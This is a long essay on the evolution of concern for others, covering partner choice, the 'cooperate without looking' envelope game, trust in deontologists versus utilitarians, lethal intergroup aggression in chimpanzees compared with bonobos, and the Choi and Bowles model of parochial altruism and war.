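
Partner choice could preserve real concern for others by giving an advantage to people whom others want as friends or mates. Asao and Buss argue that people judge one another's morals largely to choose such partners. They look for signs that someone tends to exploit or help others, remember those signs, and learn through gossip about acts they did not see. Asao and Buss cite research in which infants as young as three months avoided characters that had behaved badly.

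A skilled egoist might pass such a test by behaving well whenever anyone could find out. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) quotes a passage in which Trivers imagines someone who makes up for a misdeed out of calculation rather than feeling. Trivers argues that others should distrust this person, because the same calculation could lead him to cheat when his victim was unlikely to discover it or to survive.

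The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to acts that a calculating egoist would avoid. Suppose an owner needs someone to run a shop in a distant town, where she could not detect theft. An egoist would steal, so she won't hire him if she recognises him as one. She will hire a candidate whose guilt would stop him from stealing, and the good wage he can earn leaves him better off than the egoist.

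Emotions can work as commitments only if they are visible and hard to fake. Critics also object that such a commitment may not last, since someone could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that people can't hide it when they check how much they would give up by helping. They may hesitate, blush or ask questions. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more reliable than one who first asks how long it is.

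### Cooperating without looking

Hoffman and colleagues turned this idea into the envelope game. In each round, Player 1 receives an envelope containing the amount she would get by defecting. The amount is low with probability p and high otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability w. The letters b and c have different meanings here from those in Hamilton's rule:

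| What Player 1 does | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | a | b |
| Defects when the temptation is low | c_l | d |
| Defects when the temptation is high | c_h | d |

Both temptations are larger than a, and d is a loss. Hoffman and colleagues assume this loss is large enough that Player 2 would rather have no relationship than one in which Player 1 cooperates only when the temptation is low. In symbols, pb + (1 − p)d < 0.

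Suppose Player 1 always cooperates without looking, and Player 2 leaves if she looks. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone, when

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

The left side is what Player 1 can expect from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. She has to use the average because opening the envelope would end the relationship even if she then cooperated. But if Player 2 leaves only when she defects, she can open every envelope and defect when the temptation is high. Cooperation then requires a/(1 − w) to be at least c_h, a harder condition to meet.

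Take a = 1, w = 0.8, p = 0.8, c_l = 2 and c_h = 12, with b = 1 and d = −5 for Player 2. A lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to Player 1, and the average temptation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. Her expected totals are:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves if she looks | Player 2 leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, then always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
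| Looks, then cooperates only if the temptation is low | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always defects | 4 | 4 |

If Player 2 punishes looking, Player 1's best choice is not to look. If he ignores it, she earns 8.9 by waiting for a large temptation, and he loses an average of 0.2 per round instead of gaining 1. With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if the high temptation is at most 17, but cooperation with looking is an equilibrium only if it is at most 5. When the high temptation is between 5 and 17, Player 1 must avoid weighing it if she wants a partner.

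Player 2 gains nothing directly from leaving someone who looks and then cooperates, but he does better by paying attention to looking if there is even a small chance that Player 1 will look. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from many random mixtures. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking. Others ended with Player 1 always defecting and Player 2 nearly always leaving, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs, so trust may never develop. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) models the same advantage without repeated rounds.

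Someone who leaves the envelope closed might care about Player 2, obey a taboo or be devoted to a principle. The game therefore explains why selection could favour people who ignore what they stand to lose by helping, and care is one motive for doing so. Hoffman and colleagues think that this makes authentic altruism possible, even the kind that ends in martyrdom. Di Norcia argues, by contrast, that altruists who never benefited from their altruism would soon die out. Both claims can be true because selection acts on the average result of a disposition. Trust gained over many ordinary years can outweigh a small chance of dying for someone, even though the person who dies gets nothing back.

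Some findings fit the model. In experiments that Hoffman and colleagues review, people cooperated more with a stranger who had just given them a gift, but not with a friend who had given them the same gift. They took offence when close friends returned a favour immediately, but not when strangers did. In another study, participants thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of those who hesitated first.

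Researchers agree less about whether people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies in which people did, but *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure made people more self-regarding. One suggested explanation is that people need to think before they recognise that an unfamiliar laboratory game resembles everyday cooperation. Hoffman and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that people can't display love while keeping track of what they give up for it. If people could do this easily, they would have the same advantage as the tactical deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model, who spread when concealment took little effort.

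### Is conscience itself strategic?

Asao and Buss think conscience takes personal risks and benefits into account. On their account, it evolved after people had begun to judge and punish one another, and its function is to avoid punishment and earn a good reputation. It responds to whether anyone is watching, how dangerous the victim and the victim's relatives are, and how much the offender would gain. Conscience produces remorse, an apology and an offer to make amends when many people know about an offence, but it may lead the offender to deny everything and hide the evidence when hardly anyone knows.

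Asao and Buss call their theory Machiavellian, and their example of infidelity shows why. A husband may sincerely condemn affairs while his conscience allows him to have one, if he expects large enough benefits and is unlikely to be caught. They explain this hypocrisy by proposing that the psychological mechanisms people use to judge others are separate from those that guide their own behaviour. Their theory also implies that someone who doesn't expect to live long has less reason to be good, because the rewards of a good reputation come late.

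Yet Asao and Buss don't claim that people make these calculations consciously. They hold that conscience can genuinely motivate someone to resist exploiting others, and that good acts feel good to the person who does them. A woman may comfort a friend for the friend's sake even if, without her knowing it, the strength of her sympathy depends partly on how valuable the friend is to her. This would still be care, but a less reliable kind than Hoffman and colleagues describe. If her sympathy disappeared whenever nobody could find out whether she had helped, it would be much harder to call it care.

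Researchers have looked for such an effect by showing people pictures of eyes, which might make them feel watched. *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* found that people contributed more when they saw eyes, though it describes earlier results as mixed. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Players who saw eyes gave no more than those in the control conditions, and less than those who saw flowers.

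These results don't refute the strategic account, because a picture of eyes is a poor substitute for being watched by a neighbour. A stronger effect wouldn't have shown that giving is purely strategic either, because people who give something when alone and more when watched may care about both the recipient and their own reputation.

### Do people distrust utilitarians?

If people choose partners who won't abandon them for a better offer, they should be wary of utilitarians. An impartial utilitarian may ignore what she herself would lose, but she would still check what strangers could gain. Hoffman and colleagues observe that people want politicians to consider what the public would lose in a war, but not how the war would affect their own chances of re-election. People may want their friends to be less impartial than that.

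Using sacrificial dilemmas, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) found in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* that people placed more trust in those who refused to sacrifice one person to save several than in those who accepted the sacrifice. They also showed this trust in economic games with money. In a Newswise press release, Pizarro explained that people like rules against harm because these rules require respect for what others want, not because people admire strict rule-following for its own sake. A friend who follows these rules will remain loyal even when "the mathematics of doing so don't necessarily work out".

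*Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* concludes that partner choice may have selected for the intuition that such sacrifices are wrong. This goes further than the experiments, which tested whom people trust now, not what their ancestors gained from it. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people are disposed to like those who follow moral rules or those who are trustworthy, since these aren't the same. Crockett replied that people can't directly know what someone else is thinking, so they use that person's moral judgments as evidence of how he or she will treat them.

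People's stated moral judgments may mislead those deciding whom to trust. It is easy to say that you would never push a man off a footbridge to save others, and a careful egoist would say it. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets as successful. It also found more trust in people who rejected the sacrifice. But those people cooperated more than others only when contributing to a shared pot. They were no more generous in returning money that a partner had entrusted to them.

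The preference also depends on who is judging. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) varied features of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm came from acting or from failing to act. These made some difference, but participants' own views mattered much more. Participants trusted people who agreed with them about whether the sacrifice was acceptable. The average distrust of utilitarians may therefore partly reflect how many people disagree with them.

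Sacrificial dilemmas test attitudes to instrumental harm, though researchers dispute what else they measure. People who distrust someone willing to kill for the greater good might not distrust someone who simply counts everyone equally. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) compared reactions to both in four studies with 2,086 participants. People clearly preferred partners who rejected instrumental harm. They were less consistent about impartial beneficence, preferring someone who favors those close to them as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader, whose job is to serve strangers.

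Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then studied impartiality alone in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, which reports three experiments with 1,378 participants recruited through a Chinese online platform. Participants read about a firefighter who can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work might save many lives. They then learned which of the two their partner in a game thought the firefighter should save.

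In the first experiment, each of four players could put up to 100 tokens into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally. Participants put in an average of 51 tokens with an impartial partner and 56 with a partial one, a small difference given how widely contributions varied. The second experiment found a larger effect. Participants had 10 tokens and could entrust any number to the partner, who received three times that amount and could return any amount. They entrusted an average of 4.4 tokens to an impartial partner and 6.1 to a partial one. They also rated the impartial partner as much less warm (3.8 versus 5.5 out of 7) but about equally competent.

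In the third experiment, participants again trusted the impartial partner less (5.3 tokens against 6.6). But those who scored high on impartial beneficence showed no significant difference in trust or perceived warmth, and they rated the impartial partner as more competent. The published warmth averages are inconsistent, because both groups' averages are below 4 while the average for all participants is 4.7. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that lower perceived warmth explains the loss of trust.

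The partner in these experiments gave an opinion but never helped anyone. That opinion also required a man to let his mother die. The results might have been different if the partner had given up his holiday to help strangers, which would have shown impartial concern without betraying anyone close to him.

Even so, partner choice tends to reward partiality. Asao and Buss expect people to prefer a partner who is especially kind to them over one who is equally kind to everyone. Suppose Dana values every other person's welfare at 0.5 times her own, while Erik values his friend Farah's at 0.8 times his own and everyone else's at 0.1. Farah needs a favour that would make her 10 units better off and the helper 7 units worse off. Erik will do it, because 0.8 × 10 is more than 7, but Dana won't, because 0.5 × 10 is less, so Farah has good reason to choose Erik. Dana would, however, help a stranger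 gain 10 units by giving up 3, and Erik wouldn't. As Asao and Buss note, nearly everyone in a group would be better off if all its members were equally kind to everyone, but most people don't want this from a friend.

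## How do social animals treat members of their group and outsiders?

Partner choice can lead an animal to care about the companions it depends on, but it gives the animal little reason to care about strangers. Many social species treat companions and strangers very differently. Researchers have documented both kinds of treatment best in chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally related to humans and closer to them than any other living species.

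### Chimpanzees and their neighbours

Chimpanzees live in communities that share a territory. After a fight, a bystander may embrace, kiss or groom the loser, which primatologists call consolation. It looks like concern, although the bystander could also have a selfish reason to calm an animal that might otherwise attack it next.

Experiments on whether chimpanzees help others have given mixed results. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees would hand a person a stick he was struggling to reach, even without a reward. Some also released a door so that another chimpanzee could get to food. But in an earlier experiment by Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), chimpanzees could choose to feed only themselves or, with no extra effort, to feed a companion as well. They chose to feed both no more often when a companion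 was present than when there was none. Chimpanzees may help more readily when they can see what someone is trying to do.

Chimpanzees treat outsiders very differently. Groups of males patrol the edges of their territory and attack neighbours they find there. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades and counted 152 killings. Observers saw 58 of these and inferred or suspected the rest. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers. When one community attacked another, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one.

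Excluding suspected cases, 62 of 99 victims belonged to a different community from their attackers, even though chimpanzees see their own companions daily and rarely meet their neighbours. At Kanyawara in Uganda, chimpanzees met neighbours on only 1.9 per cent of the days when researchers followed them. If that rate were typical, a community would be nearly ninety times as likely to kill an outsider on a day when it met one as to kill one of its own members on any given day.

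Some anthropologists blame people for the violence, because people have cut down forests and put out food that chimpanzees fight over. Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation against the idea that killing benefits the killers. The number of males and the population density predicted killings much better than human disturbance did, although the estimates shifted when the researchers included suspected cases. ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* disagrees with their conclusion and stresses poaching, crop raiding and habitat loss where chimpanzees live beside people. These pressures can't easily explain the killings at Ngogo, also in Uganda, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and researchers never fed the chimpanzees. The community there had the highest killing rate in the study.

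Killing neighbours seems to have benefited Ngogo's chimpanzees. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they took over land where many of the victims had lived, enlarging their territory by 22 per cent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. The supply of fruit within the territory had not improved, so it doesn't explain the change. Females probably had more to eat because they had more land, and fewer neighbours were left to kill their infants. However, this is a single before-and-after comparison in one community, and the estimate for infant deaths is imprecise.

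These benefits help explain why natural selection might favour such attacks, but they don't show what motivates the attackers. An attacker that is indifferent to its neighbours might kill them for land or safety, and one that hates them might join the same raid even with nothing to gain.

### Killing former companions

At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees that had been companions began to avoid each other. Their community was the largest known, with nearly 200 members in two overlapping clusters, Western and Central. Members groomed, mated and patrolled across the clusters. On 24 June 2015, the two clusters approached each other near the middle of the territory. *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a 'civil war'* (Nicioli, 2026) reports that the animals anthropologist Aaron Sandel was watching fell silent, grimaced and touched one another for reassurance. Then the Western chimpanzees ran, and the Central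 ones chased them. According to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*, the clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks, which nobody had seen them do before.

By 2018 the Western and Central chimpanzees were separate groups with separate territories. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western chimpanzees attacked the Central group 24 times over the next seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. In 2018 the Western group had only 10 mature males and the Central group had about 30. The Central group's larger numbers did not protect it, because a raiding party only has to outnumber whoever it finds. Five Western males attacked the first victim, a young adult named Errol. Sandel thinks the Western chimpanzees also benefited from having become a close-knit group earlier.

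The cause of the split is uncertain. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) notes that several adult males who may have linked the clusters had died the year before, and that the male hierarchy changed in 2015. Competition for food and mates in such a large community may also have contributed. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. The only earlier reported split was at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees.

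Sandel cautions against calling the conflict a civil war, but he argues that it challenges the idea that human wars arise mainly from ethnic or religious differences. The Ngogo chimpanzees had no such differences and still became enemies. The attackers knew their victims and had cooperated with them for years, but this did not prevent the killings once the group had divided. If their earlier friendliness was real, it depended on a relationship that could end.

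### Bonobos

Bonobos are much more tolerant of other groups. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) studied two neighbouring groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups*, the groups met nearly 100 times in two years and spent a fifth of that period together. Ten per cent of grooming and 6 per cent of food sharing took place between members of different groups. Of the bonobos that shared food with a partner from the other group, only 14 per cent got food back from that partner during the study.

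In two bonobo groups, individuals that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with outsiders, and tended to choose outsiders who were cooperative themselves. This resembles selecting good partners from another group more than goodwill toward every stranger. The two groups also knew each other well, and the primatologist Shinya Yamamoto notes that other bonobo groups vary in how often they mix.

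Some of this cooperation was aggressive. About 15 per cent of the partnerships that attacked a third animal were between bonobos from different groups. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* reports that females regularly joined outsiders to attack males, but that when members of the same group attacked together, their targets were mostly outsiders. It also found no rise in oxytocin during these meetings between groups. Oxytocin may help mammals bond with their young and their companions, but it doesn't seem to explain why bonobos get on with their neighbours.

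Nor are bonobos gentle at home. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed individual males at Kokolopori and at Gombe and recorded every aggressive act they committed or received:

| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts | 521 | 654 |
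| Share in which the male attacked a female | 3.1% | 32.3% |
| Share in which a female attacked the male | 15.7% | 1.8% |
| Share of the male's own attacks in which he had male allies | 1.0% | 13.2% |

Aggression was 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees, and aggression involving physical contact was 3 times as frequent. Most of these acts were between males. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more.

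Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees may fight less often because their fights are more dangerous. An opponent can call on allies, and a male who alienates his companions may lose their help against neighbouring groups. If this is right, chimpanzees are more restrained with one another partly because they are prepared to fight together, and their restraint doesn't show that they are kinder.

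Findings from zoos are slightly different. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 13 groups of bonobos with nine of chimpanzees and found no overall difference in how often the two species were aggressive. Groups of the same species varied widely, and bonobo groups were among both the most and the least aggressive. As in the wild, female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did.

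The contrast in killing between bonobos and chimpanzees is firmer, although it isn't absolute. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* has since reported a death connected with a meeting between groups, but maintains that intense aggression is rarer in bonobos than in chimpanzees. Violence within bonobo groups can also be severe. Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues (2025), in *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos*, describe a rare case in which females jointly attacked a male of their own community.

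### Did bonobos domesticate themselves?

In 2012, Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham proposed that bonobos had become less aggressive through self-domestication, a process like domestication but without human breeders. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where they don't compete with gorillas and food is more plentiful and reliable than in most chimpanzee forests. According to this hypothesis, females can therefore stay together all year instead of scattering to feed, which lets them form alliances against aggressive males and mate with gentler ones. Over many generations, males should have become less aggressive as a result.

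The comparison with domestic animals rests partly on an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, and some of their descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats. Hare and colleagues argue that the bonobo's smaller teeth and lifelong playfulness are similar by-products of selection against aggression. Critics of the experiment say that Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms, where some already had unusual coats.

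Wrangham extends the idea to humans by distinguishing two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a quick response to a threat or frustration, while proactive aggression is planned. He thinks early humans joined together to kill violent bullies, which over time made people less hot-tempered but left them able to plan killings. If he is right, people could have become more pleasant to their companions while remaining dangerous to their enemies.

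The results from Kokolopori and the zoos are a problem for the bonobo version of the hypothesis. If selection had acted against aggression in general, male bonobos should fight less than male chimpanzees, and the most aggressive males should not mate the most. Bryon and colleagues conclude that bonobos have redistributed aggression between the sexes instead of reducing it. But zoo groups never meet other groups, so the zoo comparison has little bearing on lethal raids. Mouginot and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis, since male bonobos rarely attacked females. Hare accepted in The New York Times (2024) that parts of the hypothesis need refinement but defended the main contrast: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't."

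The hypothesis fits the evidence better if it is limited to severe violence and the coercion of females. Even then, it would explain restraint more directly than care, because an animal can be too placid to attack a stranger and still ignore it when it is hurt.

### Which companions will a rat free?

Researchers can test who counts as an outsider more easily in rats, because they can control which animals a rat grows up with. For *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason housed rats in pairs for two weeks. They then shut one of each pair in a narrow plastic tube with a door that its cagemate could open from outside. Over 12 daily sessions, most of the free rats learned to open the door. Few did so when the tube was empty or contained a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes and usually left some chips for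 their cagemate.

Rats evidently learn from experience which strain to help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal et al., 2014), white rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain, but generally not strangers of a strain with black heads. After living with one black-headed rat for two weeks, they also freed black-headed rats they had never met. White rats raised from birth with the black-headed strain freed strangers of that strain, but not of their own.

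It is harder to tell whether the rats cared. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) argued that the rats wanted company. In their experiment, rats opened the door faster when the trapped rat could join them than when it was released into a separate compartment. Rats in the 2011 study kept opening the door even when the freed rat stayed in a separate compartment, but they had first learned to open it when the two could be together. A trapped rat's distress might also upset the other rat, which then opens the door to relieve its own distress. In a later experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats given an anti-anxiety drug were less likely to free a companion, though they still opened a tube to get chocolate. This suggests that the rats' own distress contributes to helping, which could be true whether they felt affective empathy or only wanted relief.

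These objections weaken the evidence for an effect of strain but don't eliminate it. Even if the rats were looking for company, they preferred the company of a familiar strain, and two weeks with one member of another strain were enough to widen that preference to include that strain. Chimpanzees at Ngogo lived together for decades and still split, so the rat result doesn't show that contact generally produces lasting goodwill.

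### Meerkats, ants and octopuses

Meerkats are cooperative breeders, meaning that animals other than the parents help to raise the young. Helpers guard the pups at the burrow, often going without food for the day, and later bring them prey. They give young pups dead scorpions and older pups live ones, which lets them practise handling prey. Yet a dominant female will often kill pups born to a subordinate, and pregnant subordinates sometimes kill hers, because both are competing for a limited number of helpers. Gómez and colleagues (2016) compared causes of death in about a thousand mammal species and found that meerkats had the highest share of deaths caused by their own kind, at nearly one in five.

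A meerkat's devotion to the pups it helps feed can be genuine, since it may be responding to their begging as directly as a parent would. But the dependence on help that favours this devotion also gives breeding females a reason to kill rival litters. Shared childcare can therefore lead animals to care for some infants in their group and kill others.

Ants take cooperation further than any mammal. Worker ants rarely or never breed, and many will die defending the colony, mostly because they are helping close relatives. Ants tell colony members from outsiders by the mixture of waxy chemicals on their bodies, so they don't need to know one another individually. Workers of many species attack ants that carry a different mixture.

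This allows groups to become enormous. Argentine ants, which trade has spread around the world, form supercolonies of many nests whose workers accept one another. One supercolony stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe, from Italy to the Atlantic. In California, millions of ants die fighting along the borders between rival supercolonies. Ants in a supercolony have a wider in-group, but they still give no weight to outsiders. Cooperation in a very large group is therefore not evidence that its members are impartial, or even that they can understand other minds.

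Octopuses are intelligent animals that solve problems, explore and learn quickly, but most live alone, and many will eat a smaller octopus. Some are more sociable than researchers once thought. At a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, octopuses live in neighbouring dens, where they signal to one another, fight and throw silt. Others hunt alongside fish and sometimes punch them.

A typical octopus mother guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch. Researchers observed one deep-sea octopus off California brooding the same eggs for 53 months. Animals evidently don't need to live in groups to invest this much in their young. But an octopus mother never lives with her young, so her devotion has little opportunity to extend to companions, as some accounts suggest parental devotion did in mammals.

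### How much can a few species show?

Chimpanzees and bonobos descend from a single common ancestor, so comparing them provides only one test of a theory about why they differ. Recording more killings makes it more certain that the species differ, but it doesn't add another test of the cause. The two species differ in food, the power of females, the presence of gorillas and the importance of male alliances, so it is hard to tell which of these matter. A guess about which of two related species is friendlier to outsiders would be right half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory. Guessing correctly for five independent pairs in a row would happen only once in 32 attempts.

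More pairs may be available. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* (Grueter and Pozzi, 2025) documented tolerant or friendly meetings between groups in 68 primate species, according to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*. A species can also change its behaviour faster than it evolves. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) reports three group attacks on outside males that closely resembled chimpanzee raids. Nobody had seen gorillas do this until about a quarter of the population was living in large groups with at least three males.

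Neither chimpanzees nor bonobos are a reliable model for early humans. In AFP's *Good neighbors* (2023), the anthropologist Joan Silk warns against reconstructing human ancestors from bonobos alone, because chimpanzees are more like people in their hunting, tool use and male alliances.

This comparison can rule out simple claims more easily than it can establish causes. Chimpanzees kill outsiders, so living in groups doesn't reliably make animals care about those outside the group. Social intelligence alone probably doesn't explain why chimpanzees and bonobos differ, because both species are skilled at managing companions. How animals treat their neighbours also seems to depend on what they can gain from them and what they risk by fighting them.

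None of these species provides evidence about utilitarian reasoning. Accepting impartial utilitarianism requires some idea of everyone's welfare added together, which nobody has shown that any other animal has. After the pre-2009 attacks at Ngogo, more infants were born and survived, so the attacks may look like the sacrifice of a few for the good of many. But a utilitarian would also have counted what the 21 dead neighbours lost, and there is no sign that the attackers did. An animal that helped strangers as readily as companions would come closer to impartial concern, but its behaviour still wouldn't reveal whether it thought harming one individual to save several was right, a question researchers can put only to people.

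## Does cooperation within a group require hostility to outsiders?

People can help their group without wishing outsiders harm, and experiments that measure the two attitudes separately often find one without the other. But *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes a hypothesis, dating back to Darwin, that cooperation within human groups and violence between them evolved together. If so, ancient wars would help explain why people today make sacrifices for one another, even if they have never fought anyone.

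### A model in which altruism depends on war

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, turned this hypothesis into a simulation of early human foragers. Each simulated person inherits two traits. One determines whether they help their group at a loss to themselves (altruists) or not (non-altruists), and the other determines whether they are hostile to other groups (parochial) or not (tolerant). Choi and Bowles don't count someone as parochial merely for favouring their own group.

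The two traits combine into four types. Parochial altruists fight in wars, while parochial non-altruists help to provoke them but won't risk their lives. Tolerant people don't fight, whether or not they are altruists.

In peacetime, both altruism and parochialism are a disadvantage. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit worth 0.02, but all 26 members of the group share it, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, for example by trading. If half of a group are altruists and half of the other group are tolerant, a peaceful meeting leads to these payoffs:

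| Type | Share of the group's benefit | Cost of helping | Gain from the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerant altruist | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Parochial non-altruist | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Tolerant non-altruist | 0.010 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

People with higher payoffs have more children, so without war tolerant non-altruists would take over.

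War can reverse this. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, give the full procedure. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 26 tolerant non-altruists, and mutation introduces the other types. Each generation then goes through the following steps:

1. Each group meets another. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − f_i^T f_j^T, where f_i^T and f_j^T are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups.
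2. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability |Δ|, the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid war, much as chimpanzees mostly attack neighbours they outnumber.
3. In a war, the side with the larger share of fighters wins with probability ½ + ½|Δ|. Otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, each fighter on both sides has a 14 per cent chance of dying.
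4. If one side wins, each surviving member of the losing group dies with probability 2.5 × |Δ|. The winners' children replace the dead of both groups.
5. The members of each group play the game that produces the shared benefit, and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the new generation then moves to other groups at random.

Suppose 40 per cent of one group are tolerant and 50 per cent are fighters, while 60 per cent of the other group are tolerant and 30 per cent are fighters. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The shares of fighters differ by 0.2, so the overall probability of war is 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. If there is a war, the group with the larger share of fighters wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

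The stronger group loses about 7 per cent of its members when it wins, because half of them fight and 14 per cent of those die. The weaker group loses about 4 per cent in the fighting and then half of the rest, or 52 per cent in total. Parochial altruists make up about 46 per cent of the surviving winners, whose children replace the dead. They were only 30 per cent of the defeated group, so the victory makes them more common there.

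Fighting still puts the individual at a disadvantage. An extra fighter raises the stronger group's chance of winning a war by only about 2 percentage points but runs a 14 per cent risk of death. Choi and Bowles calculate that parochial altruists would have more children if they became tolerant, stopped being altruists or did both, even though their group would then be more likely to lose. Parochial altruism can spread anyway because evenly matched groups seldom fight. Parochial altruists therefore tend to fight groups that have fewer of them, and much of the benefit of winning goes to other parochial altruists.

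Over 50,000 generations, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two stable states. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people are altruists and about 15 per cent are parochial. Only 4 per cent are both, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85 per cent of people have each trait, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War then kills 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles consider this a modest requirement, since an estimate from archaeology and studies of foragers is more than three times as high.

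Neither state consists mainly of tolerant altruists, although a world of them would be the richest. Each person would gain 0.036 per generation if everyone were a tolerant altruist, compared with 0.026 if everyone were a tolerant non-altruist and 0.01 if everyone were a parochial altruist. But anyone who stopped contributing in a population of tolerant altruists would gain about 0.045, so non-altruists would spread.

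Kinship, reciprocity and partner choice can all sustain altruism without war. Choi and Bowles left these out, so their work doesn't show that altruism needs war.

### Genes or experience?

According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic interpretation of the model implausible, and critics have objected to the assumptions that Choi and Bowles used to fit it to early human life. One critic they cite, Dyble (2021), argues that whether altruism evolves through war depends heavily on how populations are structured and on how many fighters and civilians die.

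The original simulations already showed some of this sensitivity. When groups were larger or more people moved between them, the groups became more alike, so wars were rarer and parochial altruists less common. Choi and Bowles acknowledged that nobody had found the genes in their model. They claimed only that a genetic predisposition to war, if there is one, could have evolved together with altruism in this way, and they added that teaching and experience can redirect or even override human parochialism.

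The model can also be read as describing how war and peace change people's preferences during their lives or over a few generations. On this reading, people caught up in a conflict should become both more altruistic toward their group and more hostile to its enemies. This prediction is easier to test than a claim about the distant past, but only if researchers can measure altruism and hostility separately.

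### Why generous people can look more prejudiced

Earlier studies often asked people to divide money between themselves and either a member of their group or an outsider. Researchers inferred that people were parochial if they gave more to members. But someone who keeps all the money gives members and outsiders the same amount, so selfish people can look impartial even if they hate outsiders.

The method can also mislead when nobody hates anyone. Suppose Ivo and Lena both value an outsider's welfare half as much as a member's. Ivo's weight on members (α) is 0.4 and his weight on outsiders (γ) is 0.2, while Lena's are 0.8 and 0.4. Each can give up 1 to make another person 2 better off. Ivo won't do this for anyone, because even a member's gain is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to him. Lena will do it for a member, whose gain is worth 1.6 to her, but not for an outsider, whose gain is worth 0.8.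 She looks more parochial than Ivo, although she cares twice as much about outsiders as he does.

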